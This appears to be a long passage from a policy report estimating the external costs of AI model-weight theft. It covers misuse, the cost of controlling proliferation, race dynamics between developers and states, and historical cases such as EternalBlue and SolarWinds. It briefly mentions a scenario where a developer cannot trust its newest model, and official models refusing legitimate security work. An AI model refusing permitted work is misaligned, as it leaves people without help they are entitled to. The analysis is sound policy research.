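So far the example leaves out the possibility of a disaster such as an engineered pandemic. If a theft adds a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster, the expected cost of that added risk is 0.1% of $10 trillion, or $10 billion. This brings the total to $16.7 billion, most of which comes from an event that almost certainly won't happen.

Only that chance changes between rows of the table. The last two columns give the external cost ratio γ for two private losses from the previous section: $0.6 billion in diverted sales and a $50 billion fall in the company's value. All the figures are illustrative and cover only misuse, not any harm from the loss of a national lead in AI.

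| Extra chance of catastrophe | Total misuse cost | γ if the developer loses $0.6 billion | γ if the developer loses $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6.7 billion | 11 | 0.13 |
| 0.01% | $7.7 billion | 13 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | $16.7 billion | 28 | 0.33 |
| 1% | $106.7 billion | 178 | 2.1 |

The catastrophe accounts for more than half of the total once its added probability exceeds about 0.067%, or 1 in 1,500. Nobody has measured this probability, and it's hard to see how anyone could. Even if a trial found a large effect on laboratory skills, we still wouldn't know how many people want to cause a pandemic or how many of them would succeed. One reasonable person could put the added probability at 0.01% and another at 1%, and their totals would differ by a factor of 14.

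The probability must also include only the risk that the theft adds. If a free model will create the same danger four months later, the theft may only bring the disaster forward, in which case most of the $10 billion shouldn't count. It should count if the world would have used those months to prepare, for instance by screening orders for dangerous genetic material more carefully.

A government might reasonably decide to pay for protection against a 0.1% chance of losing $10 trillion, but it should recognise that it is making a judgement about an unmeasured risk. The case for a large γ is firmer when it rests on cyberattacks, though even there the tests measure what a model can do rather than how much victims would lose.

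### How control weakens over time

The value of t depends on how quickly an ability spreads without theft. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of the final training run for frontier models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, by about fourfold a year for a model as good as GPT-4, according to Ord (2025).

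Sytsma, a RAND researcher, built an economic model of how the falling cost of acquiring dangerous abilities affects attempts to keep them from untrustworthy groups. In the model, each group compares what an ability is worth to it with what it would cost to acquire. As the cost falls, more groups want the ability, until they outnumber the groups the authorities are willing to allow it. The authorities then have to stop the rest, and may eventually be unable to afford to.

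For example, suppose an ability costs $100 million to acquire at first, $25 million after a year and about $6 million after two. Five groups would pay $100 million for it, 20 would pay at least $25 million and 100 would pay at least $7 million. The authorities will let ten groups have it and must spend $5 million a year to stop each additional group. At first they have nobody to stop. After a year they must stop ten groups, which costs $50 million, and after two years they must stop 90, which costs $450 million. If their budget is $200 million, control fails in the second year even though the policy hasn't changed.

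Sytsma concludes that control fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. In the example, control would fail only if the cost kept falling, more groups wanted the ability than the authorities would accept, and enforcement became too expensive. The authorities could make access more expensive, through export controls or rules for cloud companies, or find cheaper ways to watch each group. If watching each group cost $2 million, the bill after two years would be $180 million, which they could still afford. Stopping technical progress would be much harder. Sytsma expects controls can delay the spread of an ability but may not contain it permanently.

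A theft shortens that time. If someone published a stolen copy at the start of the example, any group with enough computing power could have the ability without paying to develop it. The authorities might face 90 unwelcome groups immediately instead of two years later. The public would pay for the extra enforcement even if all 90 attacks failed, and the developer's accounts would not include that cost.

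Strict rules on official access can also increase demand for stolen models. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models how users choose between channels that society can monitor and channels that it can't. Policies that change how expensive or difficult one channel is compared with the other can steer people towards the monitored channel, have little effect, or speed up uncontrolled spread. For example, a security researcher whose official model refuses legitimate work might turn to an open-weight model, or to a leaked one if it were better. Developers that limit dangerous abilities to approved customers therefore have to make approval easy enough to get for those who should have it.

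### The benefits of wider access

Some people think the risks of spreading AI get too much attention compared with the benefits. Stout argues that billions of devices are under threat and need protection, which a $200-a-month subscription to a leading model can't provide on that scale. Open models that run locally could detect fraudulent emails, review activity logs and check computers for signs of attack. He points out that DARPA, the American military's research agency, released the systems from its AI Cyber Challenge as open source. Hugging Face has already benefited from open models, using them to investigate the attack on its own servers.

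Open weights also save customers money. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can host an open model, and that competition between hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. These savings reduce L_E. If a leaked model did $6.7 billion of extra harm in four months and brought outsiders $8 billion of extra benefits, L_E would be minus $1.3 billion. Adding $10 billion for the chance of a catastrophe would raise it to $8.7 billion.

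A theft is likely to bring fewer benefits than a lawful release of the same model. A thief who keeps the copy secret gives outsiders nothing. If the thief publishes it, criminals will use it, but hospitals, banks and government departments will probably avoid a stolen product, so the leak would help attackers more than the defenders who need it most. This imbalance is smaller for a lawful open model.

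A developer that publishes a model can also choose which model to release and when. It can test the model, warn software companies about weaknesses it finds in their products, and wait until they fix them. The Manhattan Institute proposes that American developers release capable open models on a predictable schedule, after each has passed an independent risk evaluation, in exchange for legal protection when they cooperate on security. It accepts that the range of models both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish may be narrow. A thief might take a model that is not safe enough to publish, or one the developer has not finished testing.

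Supporters of wider access can also favor strong security or some limits on access. Stout wants AI companies to protect their systems better before they ask governments to restrict open models. Otherwise, he argues, the companies would escape the consequences of their security failures while the public bore the remaining risk. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner objects to making permanent denial of access the goal, especially beyond a couple of years, but accepts that limits on access may be part of a broader strategy.

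They disagree with advocates of tighter control largely about how much a delay helps. For cyberattacks, even four months could matter. AISI reported that two models had solved Zero Energy only about eight months after it reported that a model had taken over its weakly defended network. An organisation that spent four months replacing its oldest systems would be much harder to attack when an equivalent free model became available.

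## Effects on the race between developers and between states

A theft can harm people who never encounter the stolen copy, because it may lead AI developers to work faster and less carefully. If this causes an accident with a powerful AI system, the victims could be anywhere. This harm is the race part of the external cost, L_E. It is even harder to estimate than the harm from misuse, and some people argue that it has the opposite sign, because a lead that rivals can steal is less worth racing for.

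### How a theft shortens the lead

Suppose a developer is eight months ahead of its closest rival and wants to spend three months testing a new model before using it to build the next one. It can do that and still be five months ahead. If the rival steals the model and takes a month to get it working, the lead falls to one month. Three months of testing could now put the developer two months behind, so it might test for two weeks instead.

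After a theft, the leader may regain part of its lead if the rival can't build the next generation of models itself. This recovery is less likely if the stolen model is good at AI research, because the rival could use it to help build a successor.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at every cognitive task) leaves less time for safety work. If development goes twice as fast, they reason, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a more dangerous one arrives. Safety tests also lose much of their value if the race keeps the developer from stopping when a model fails them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that safety researchers may need advanced models to study, so slower development could slow safety research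 too. But new laws and agreements between countries take time however good the models are. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would divert resources from safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it.

Most of the cost of an accident would fall on outsiders, and the developer could lose no more than it was worth. Suppose rushed testing adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost outsiders $10 trillion and destroy a developer worth $1 trillion. The added expected cost is $10 billion to outsiders and $1 billion to the developer. The developer's accounts would show the savings from shorter testing but neither of these expected costs.

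### A model of teams cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

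Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that team. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable one wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second, Δ:

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

For example, let Δ be 0.3 and e be 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the follower could win with a level just under 0.5. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.5 to the follower, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so the follower would lower its safety level to win. If the leader chose 0.6, the follower would have to drop below 0.3 to win, and winning would then be worth less than the 0.3 it would get by letting the leader win. So 0.6 is the safest level the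 leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake it.

| Leader's margin, Δ | Disaster probability if e = 0.5 | Disaster probability if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

In the model, a theft that let the follower catch up with the leader would reduce Δ to zero, and the leader would drop all its precautions. Disaster would then be certain, but that result comes from the model's simplicity and is not a forecast. It is still plausible that theft would reduce precautions, because a developer with a rival close behind has less room to be careful.

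The formula also assumes that the leader knows how close its rival is. A leader that doesn't know about the theft keeps its safety level at 0.6, and the thief can win with a level only slightly lower, so the chance of disaster stays close to 40%. It rises to 100% only if the leader finds out and responds. Armstrong and colleagues similarly found, more generally, that the danger is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Announcing a theft may therefore make the race more dangerous, even if it helps outsiders protect themselves.

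A public leak could also bring in more competitors, if they had enough computing power. When nobody knows anyone's capability, and capabilities range from 0 to 1, the probability of disaster at e = 1 is 1 − 1/n for n teams, so it rises from 50% with two teams to 67% with three.

### The argument that security encourages racing

*Hot Take*, a short forum post, makes the opposing case by imagining two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, and hardly anyone would pay for it. If theft were impossible, whoever built a sufficiently powerful AI first could dominate everyone else, so companies and countries would have an enormous incentive to race. The real world is in between, and each improvement in security might make racing more attractive.

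Let V be the prize for finishing first and q the probability that someone steals the winning model (in the section on the developer's own losses, q was the probability of discovery). If a theft makes the prize worthless, the leader expects to receive:

(1 − q)V

Suppose the winning developer gets a prize of $500 billion, but loses all of it if its weights are stolen. With a 60% chance of theft, the expected value of winning is $200 billion. If better security cuts that chance to 10%, the expected value rises to $450 billion. Suppose also that the developer could raise its chance of winning by ten percentage points by skipping some tests, at an expected cost to itself of $30 billion. It would run the tests if security were weak, because skipping them would bring in only $20 billion, but it would skip them if security were strong, because that would bring in $45 billion.

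Security also makes losing worse, because the loser can no longer catch up by stealing. Suppose a theft splits the prize equally between winner and loser instead of destroying it. The winner then expects (1 − q)V + qV/2 and the loser expects qV/2, so winning is still worth (1 − q)V more than losing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing because current security is weak. They write that developers generally operate at about SL2 or SL3 and can't prevent theft by a state, so a country that races to get far ahead probably won't stay there. If developers reached SL5, this objection would be much weaker.

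A formal model by Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives some support to the idea that a smaller prize slows the race. In the model, laboratories choose how much of their computing power to put into making AI more capable. A laboratory that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but bears only part of the danger it adds. In the baseline case, three laboratories race through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The 75% is an assumption, which Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

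When Gan reduces the prize from half to a quarter of the industry's final value, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. If the rest of the industry's value stays the same, the prize has to shrink by two-thirds to fall to that share, which corresponds to a 67% chance of theft in the formula above.

Gan also considers what would happen if every laboratory published its findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, and the laboratories would slow to the pace they would choose together, at which the chance of catastrophe is about 6%. This looks like the insecure extreme in *Hot Take*, but a real theft usually helps one rival rather than everyone, and it may come months after training. Even real open releases fall short of immediate publication by everyone, for reasons that Gan says include delay, private research and access by foreign rivals.

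Theft could also make the race in Gan's model more dangerous. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories and 75% with three. If stolen weights let a third laboratory with enough computing power join, the added competition could outweigh the effect of a smaller prize. Gan doesn't model theft, so we can't tell from the model which effect would be larger.

*Hot Take* points out that OpenAI had raised $40 billion even though states could probably steal its models. If theft made the prize worthless, investors should have refused. A likely explanation is that a thief can take only a small part of the commercial prize, because the thief needs chips and customers and the stolen copy soon goes out of date. If a theft destroys just 10% of V, the leader in the example expects $470 billion with weak security and $495 billion with strong security. Skipping the tests would bring in $47 billion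 or $49.5 billion, and the leader would skip them with either level of security.

A military advantage is easier to steal than a commercial one, because much of its value may depend on nobody else having the same model. The argument that security encourages racing is therefore more convincing for states than for companies.

### When close rivals slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up. The leaders of several other companies supported him. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examined when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them.

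In their model, safety research advances at a fixed speed. Whenever the leading firm's AI is more capable than safety research can handle, there is some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Each firm can watch the other and change its speed at any time. The paper compares two patterns of behaviour, racing and pacing. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, the leader may stop to let the follower catch up, and then both advance only as fast as safety research.

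The result depends on the size of the risk, summarised by a single number, λ. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit.

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.
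- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing isn't.

In one of their examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At a risk of 0.9, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can make that happen alone. A leader that slows down against a rival determined to race loses its lead.

A theft that let the follower catch up with the leader might have a very different effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model than in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If the firms were willing to pace, they could start doing so sooner, because the leader wouldn't have to wait for the follower. The effects differ largely because Armstrong's teams choose their safety once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can reward restraint and punish its absence over time. Even so, two evenly matched firms will keep racing if safety research is too far behind them.

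Secrecy makes pacing harder. If firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay, one can build a lead before the other responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that a long enough delay makes pacing impossible when risk is at intermediate levels. A rival that secretly used a stolen model could exploit such a delay, and suspicion of theft alone might stop two firms from trusting each other.

Evidence on how people behave in such races is limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A theft might therefore make the follower more careful by bringing it level with the leader, while putting more pressure on the leader.

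A laboratory game may leave out the harm that matters most. In the game that language models play in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5. Unsafe choices raise the chance that the company will lose everything it has won, but its failure harms no one else, whereas real developers would be risking other people's safety as well as their own money.

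### How rival states might respond

If the thief is a state, other countries may lose security even if no accident happens. Their loss belongs in L_E, although any benefit to the thief's allies would reduce L_E. The size of their loss depends on what the thief does with the model and how its rivals react.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, shows how a theft could intensify a race. In early 2027, China steals the weights of the leading American model. The United States responds with tighter security and with cyberattacks on the main Chinese developer. Later, when the American company finds signs that it can't trust its newest model, the company's small lead becomes an argument against pausing. The scenario illustrates the mechanism, but it isn't evidence that a real theft would have these effects.

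Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating them through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their example, a conflict might escalate from spying to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks, and finally to physical attacks on data centres. They put the theft of weights at the same level of escalation as secretly degrading a rival's training run.

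Strong security might also backfire, because a state that could no longer catch up by stealing might turn to something more violent. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that trying to keep out a superpower would increase the risk of escalation, and they doubt that it would work. They say the effort could take years and drive away foreign researchers, and they estimate that Chinese nationals make up more than 10% of researchers at most American AI companies. They recommend defending against well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders instead, and argue that publishing weights that could help with weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower.

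However, a state could steal a model and then disable the developer's data centres to get ahead, so leaving the weights easy to steal is an unreliable way to keep the peace. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted gave their highest score for importance to a national strategy for deterring states from both theft and sabotage. Only 14 people took part in the workshop, and they were ranking priorities for AI security rather than estimating effects on the race. Still, deterrence might reduce theft without requiring developers to isolate their researchers, and that isolation was one of Hendrycks and colleagues' main objections.

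### What decides the size and sign

The formula from *Racing to the Precipice* can combine the two main effects of better security. Security helps the leader keep its margin, Δ, but it may also increase enmity, e, because losing becomes more permanent. Suppose Δ is 0.1 and e is 0.5 with weak security, so the leader's safety level, Δ/e, is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If strong security raises Δ to 0.3 and e to 1, the chance of disaster falls to 70%. If it raises e to 1 but Δ only to 0.15, the chance rises to 85%. Security makes the race safer when it increases the lead by a larger percentage than it increases enmity, but nobody has measured either effect.

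An unexpected theft can't discourage investments that companies have already made, so its main effect is to shorten the lead. If companies expect models to leak, however, some may invest less. The race part of L_E is therefore more likely to be positive for a single unexpected theft than for weak security in general.

The leader must also be willing to use its extra time for safety. If it would rush anyway, losing the lead makes little difference to the risk. Even a careful leader may have limited influence. In Gan's baseline, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57% if one of the three laboratories almost stops its capability research, and to 6% if all three do. Gan assumes that laboratories always devote the same share of their computing power to safety, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the rate of safety learning as given, so neither model can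 show how much of a longer lead a developer would use to make its AI safer.

These disagreements could change the total substantially. If a theft raises the chance of a $10 trillion accident by 0.1 percentage points, the race part of L_E is $10 billion. If the theft instead discourages racing and lowers the chance by 0.05 percentage points, the race part is minus $5 billion. Adding the $6.7 billion of misuse from the previous section's example, but not the chance of a misuse catastrophe, would put L_E between $1.7 billion and $16.7 billion. For a developer that loses $0.6 billion, the external cost ratio γ would range from about 3 to 28.

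## Earlier thefts in which outsiders paid most of the cost

Most of the figures behind γ so far have been invented, because no publicly known theft of weights has a cost estimate. Older cases provide some real numbers. People used uranium centrifuge designs, an American government hacking tool and software updates from the company SolarWinds to harm outsiders. In the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, by contrast, the main damage came from stopping the company's own production.

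### Centrifuge designs from URENCO

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas to concentrate the form of uranium used as fuel in power stations, and the same technology can produce uranium for bombs. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked at a Dutch laboratory that did contract research for URENCO, a European uranium enrichment company. He passed centrifuge secrets to Pakistan, which set up an enrichment laboratory in 1976 and went on to build nuclear weapons. His network later supplied centrifuge designs and nuclear materials to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

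URENCO probably lost very little. It kept its own designs, and its customers were never likely to buy reactor fuel from a Pakistani weapons laboratory. In 2018 it made a profit of €511 million on revenue of nearly €2 billion. No public estimate of its loss from the theft seems to exist, so γ is unknown.

The outsiders' loss is even harder to estimate, because it includes inspections, sanctions, years of diplomacy and a higher risk of nuclear war. Suppose the spread of the designs raised the annual chance of a nuclear war costing $10 trillion by 0.01 percentage points. The expected cost would be $1 billion a year, or $30 billion over 30 years. If URENCO lost $100 million, γ would be 300. If the added risk were a tenth as large, γ would be 30, and we have no way to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

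Pakistan might also have built a bomb without Khan's help. It founded the laboratory in response to India's first nuclear test in 1974, so it had a strong motive anyway, and the theft may mainly have saved it time. Libya had been trying to get nuclear weapons since the 1970s, but a copy of the designs was of limited use to it because it couldn't build and run the machines. When it gave up its programme in 2003, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency described the programme as still "in the very initial stages of development".

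Preventing the theft might have been cheap, closer in cost to the $50 washing machine hose than to a defence against a state's top-priority operation. Frits Veerman, a photographer at the Dutch laboratory, noticed that Khan was asking for more and more information and warned about spying. Nobody acted on the warning, and Veerman lost his job. About 40 years passed before a Dutch authority recognised that he had been right to speak up.

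The British and Dutch governments each own a third of URENCO, so some of the damage to international security fell on the company's owners. But Khan worked for a contractor, which had much less at stake. Even an owner who cares about the wider harm has to make sure that everyone with access to the secrets has a reason to protect them.

### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

The US National Security Agency (NSA) built EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into computers through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The NSA kept the flaw from Microsoft for several years so that it could use it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then obtained the tool and published it.

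Attackers used it in two worms, programs that spread by themselves between computers. WannaCry infected more than 300,000 computers in May 2017, encrypting files and demanding a ransom of $300 to $600. Estimates of its cost go up to $4 billion. NotPetya followed in June, starting in Ukraine. It looked like ransomware but mostly destroyed data. According to Fortune (2018), the American and British governments blamed Russia, which denied it and pointed out that NotPetya had infected Russian computers too.

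The White House estimated that NotPetya did $10 billion of damage. A list on the magazine platform Zinio gives the losses that some of the largest victims reported:

| Company | Reported loss |
|---|---|
| Merck (pharmaceuticals) | $870 million |
| FedEx (deliveries) | $400 million |
| Saint-Gobain (construction) | $384 million |
| Maersk (shipping) | $300 million |
| Mondelēz (snacks) | $188 million |
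| Reckitt Benckiser (household products) | $129 million |

These six losses come to about $2.3 billion, less than a quarter of the White House total. The figures may not all measure the same thing. Fortune described Maersk's $300 million as the cost of replacing tens of thousands of computers, while *Moving Fast and Breaking Things* (2019), a paper on preventable computer failures, described a loss of $200 million to $300 million as lost revenue.

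Only part of the $14 billion in damage from the two worms can be blamed on the loss of EternalBlue. WannaCry depended heavily on it, but *Vulnerabilities and Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (2021) explains that NotPetya had other ways to spread. It first reached victims through an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program whose servers the attackers had broken into. Once inside a network, it collected passwords and used them to reach other machines. Microsoft had patched the Windows flaw months earlier, but the stolen passwords put even patched computers at risk, according to SmarterMSP, a trade blog for companies that manage other firms' computers.

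The misuse formula, which subtracts the harm that would have happened anyway, also applies here. If WannaCry would have done 10% of its damage without EternalBlue, and NotPetya 50% to 80%, then EternalBlue accounts for $3.6 billion of WannaCry's damage and $2 billion to $5 billion of NotPetya's, or $5.6 billion to $8.6 billion in total. The percentages are guesses, but even the higher total is well below the $14 billion in damage that the two attacks did together.

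Some of the victims could also have limited the damage themselves. *Moving Fast and Breaking Things* argues that if Maersk had divided its network by country, as standard advice recommended, NotPetya would have affected only its Ukrainian office. Maersk could restore major parts of its central login system only because a power cut had kept one office offline during the attack. But Maersk's mistake doesn't necessarily reduce EternalBlue's share. If either dividing the network or keeping the tool secret would have prevented the loss, each failure was responsible for all of it, and the shares add up to more than 100%.

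The NSA's own loss is not public. The agency lost a useful tool, and perhaps the intelligence it would have gathered with it. If the loss was $100 million, γ would be between 56 and 86. If the lost intelligence was worth several billion dollars, γ could be close to 1.

The NSA had no profits to protect and was supposed to serve the American public, so in principle it should have cared about more of the damage than a company would. But Saint-Gobain of France, Maersk of Denmark and Reckitt Benckiser of Britain bore more than a third of the losses in the table, and Ukrainian victims bore others. A government agency may still have too little reason to prevent harm to people in other countries.

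### A measured ratio from NotPetya

*Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) found that NotPetya's damage spread from the companies the worm hit directly to their customers, amplifying the initial drop in profits fourfold. If that figure includes the initial drop, customers lost three times as much as the direct victims; otherwise, they lost four times as much. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more. Cash reserves and bank credit lines helped companies cope, but the disruption had lasting effects on which firms they did business with.

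This suggests a γ of 3 or 4 for a company deciding whether to divide its own network. It is the best measured value in any of these cases, but it isn't the γ for the loss of EternalBlue, because the companies studied never held the tool. It is also an average across them and leaves out members of the public, such as people who had to wait for a delivery or a medicine.

The dollar amounts are less certain than the ratio may suggest. Roland (2020) reported in *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers* that the study's original estimate of customers' losses was $15 billion. That is more than the White House's estimate for the entire attack, so the two estimates can't cover the same losses. Adding them could still count some losses twice.

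### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells network-management software. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in one of its updates. About 18,000 customers installed it, and nobody noticed for months. The American government attributed the attack to Russia and said it appeared to be an effort to gather intelligence. Of the cases in this section, this one is the most similar to a state secretly using a stolen model, because the attackers could benefit without selling anything or competing with SolarWinds.

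SolarWinds's own costs are unusually well documented. Its accounts list what it spent on investigations, repairs, lawsuits and free help for customers, minus insurance payments. These net costs were $3.5 million in 2020, $33.1 million in 2021, $26.2 million in 2022, minus $2.1 million in 2023 (probably because insurance payments exceeded that year's costs) and $10.3 million in 2024. The total is about $71 million, roughly a tenth of one year's revenue. It doesn't include the extra money SolarWinds spent on better security afterwards.

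Most customers seem to have stayed. Revenue was $717 million in 2020, $719 million in both 2021 and 2022, and $797 million in 2024. It might have grown faster without the attack, and the $71 million doesn't include any revenue lost that way.

SolarWinds also agreed to pay $26 million to settle a lawsuit by its shareholders, according to SecurityWeek. The $71 million already includes this, because the company counts settlements among its incident costs. The money compensated investors for the fall in the share price but did not help the organisations the attackers had spied on. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, also sued SolarWinds, but the two sides agreed to dismiss the case without an admission of wrongdoing, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn.

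Estimates of the outsiders' costs are much further apart. At the high end, American companies and agencies might have to spend $100 billion on repairs, according to CQ-Roll Call's *Cleaning up SolarWinds hack may cost as much as $100 billion* (2021). Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker who ran a security company, told CQ-Roll Call that the true cost could be hundreds of billions of dollars. He multiplied the cost of responding to a breach by 18,000, the total number of customers that had installed the bad update.

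The attackers went further into only a small fraction of those customers' networks. The White House later counted at least nine federal agencies and 100 companies among these victims, Cybersecurity Dive reported. $100 billion spread over 18,000 customers is about $5.6 million each. If only those 109 organisations spent that much, they spent about $0.6 billion. If the others spent $50,000 each checking their systems, they add about $0.9 billion, for a total of $1.5 billion. This rough illustration shows how much the $100 billion depends on treating every customer as a serious victim.

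The lowest estimate covers only insured losses. The security-rating company BitSight and the risk-modelling firm Kovrr put these at $90 million, compared with more than $3 billion for NotPetya, according to Bloomberg Law's *Insurers’ Bill for SolarWinds Hack Estimated at Just $90 Million* (2021). Federal agencies rarely buy cyber insurance, so the figure leaves out many of the most important victims. It may also include payments to SolarWinds itself.

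None of these figures includes the value of the secrets that Russia obtained. The government's later spending isn't a good measure of that loss either. The Council on Foreign Relations expected Congress to provide $1 billion for modernising federal technology and thought that replacing old systems would cost billions more. Many of those systems needed replacing anyway, so most of that money is not damage from the attack.

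SolarWinds' shareholders lost more than the company's accounts suggest. The share price fell 34% within days, according to BLB&G, the law firm that represented shareholders. The company's accounts valued its equity at $3 billion at the end of 2020. If we use that as a rough stand-in for its market value, a 34% fall is about $1 billion, or 14 times the reported costs. The choice between the two losses changes γ as much as it did for the imaginary AI developer:

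| Outsiders' cost | γ if SolarWinds lost $71 million | γ if it lost $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $90 million (insured losses only) | 1.3 | 0.09 |
| $1.5 billion (the illustration above) | 21 | 1.5 |
| $100 billion (CQ-Roll Call) | 1,400 | 100 |

The $100 billion figure is probably far too high and the $90 million figure too low. A γ well above 1 seems likely if we measure the company's loss by its reported costs, but is less clear if we use the fall in its value. SolarWinds shows that a company can recover from a serious security failure without paying most of its customers' costs, but it doesn't give us a reliable estimate of the gap.

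### Jaguar Land Rover

The attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) stopped its production for five weeks from 1 September 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that estimates the cost of cyberattacks, calculated that the attack caused £1.9 billion in damage and affected about 5,000 businesses, according to the BBC's *JLR hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history, say analysts*. The centre gave a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion for the damage.

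A developer whose weights have been copied can carry on as before, but JLR's factories stood idle, so it had a strong reason of its own to prevent the attack. Its suppliers had no orders to fill, and some risked bankruptcy, according to The Record's *Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack cost $2.5 billion, says monitoring group*. γ depends heavily on how the £1.9 billion cost divides between JLR and its suppliers. GB News' *Jaguar Land Rover hack cost £1.9bn* reported that the vast majority came from lost manufacturing at all of them, but it did not separate JLR's losses from its suppliers'.

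If JLR bore three-quarters of the cost, γ was about 0.3, and if it bore half, γ was 1. National Technology News' *Jaguar Land Rover hack estimated at £1.9bn as fallout hits suppliers* reports that analysts put the loss at around £50 million a week during the shutdown. If that was JLR's own loss, it came to £250 million over five weeks, leaving £1.65 billion for everyone else and a γ of 6.6. But this excludes the cost of repairing its systems and restarting production slowly, so JLR's share was probably larger and γ smaller.

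Even 6.6 is far below the highest values for the other cases, and it may overstate society's loss. Some buyers will have waited for their car or bought one from a competitor, whose gain partly offsets JLR's loss. The government's £1.5 billion loan guarantee doesn't belong in the total. It would cost taxpayers money only if JLR failed to repay, and it was meant to support suppliers whose losses the estimate already includes.

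### Comparing the cases with stolen weights

| Case | What the attackers gained | Holder's or victim's own cost | Outsiders' cost | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URENCO | Reusable centrifuge designs | No public estimate, probably small | No reliable estimate | Unknown |
| EternalBlue | A reusable hacking tool | Not public | Perhaps $5.6 billion to $8.6 billion of the $14 billion from both worms | Unknown |
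| Companies hit by NotPetya | Nothing reusable | Lost profits | Three or four times as much (Crosignani and colleagues) | 3 or 4 |
| SolarWinds | Access to customers' networks | $71 million in its accounts; about $1 billion for shareholders | $90 million (BitSight and Kovrr) to $100 billion (CQ-Roll Call) | 0.09 to 1,400 |
| Jaguar Land Rover | Little that was reusable | Uncertain, probably over £250 million | The rest of £1.9 billion (Cyber Monitoring Centre) | Probably below 7 |

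The URENCO and EternalBlue thefts most closely resemble the theft of model weights, because in both cases the thief got a copy that could be used repeatedly and passed on. Khan's network supplied several countries, while URENCO kept its designs and its business. EternalBlue spread even faster. WannaCry and NotPetya, which both used it, appeared less than seven weeks apart, and investigators suspect North Korea of the first and Russia of the second. Once the tool was public, neither the NSA nor the original thief could control who used it. Much of the harm also occurred far from the holder, in places where it had no customers and little responsibility. These are also the two cases for which γ is unknown.

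Stolen weights would be harder to use than EternalBlue. WannaCry ran on its victims' own computers, so its makers didn't need a data centre, but a frontier model needs expensive chips. In this respect the weights are more like centrifuge designs, which are of little use without factories and skilled people. Libya's failed programme is only partly reassuring, though, because a state that already has data centres is better prepared to run a stolen model than Libya was to enrich uranium.

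The weights would probably also lose their value sooner than centrifuge designs from the 1970s, which were still worth buying decades later. Epoch AI estimates that open models catch up in four months. A stolen item that does $1 billion of extra harm a year would do only $0.3 billion in that time, compared with $30 billion over 30 years. EternalBlue falls somewhere in between, because Microsoft's patch made it useless against updated computers but it kept working against the many that nobody had updated.

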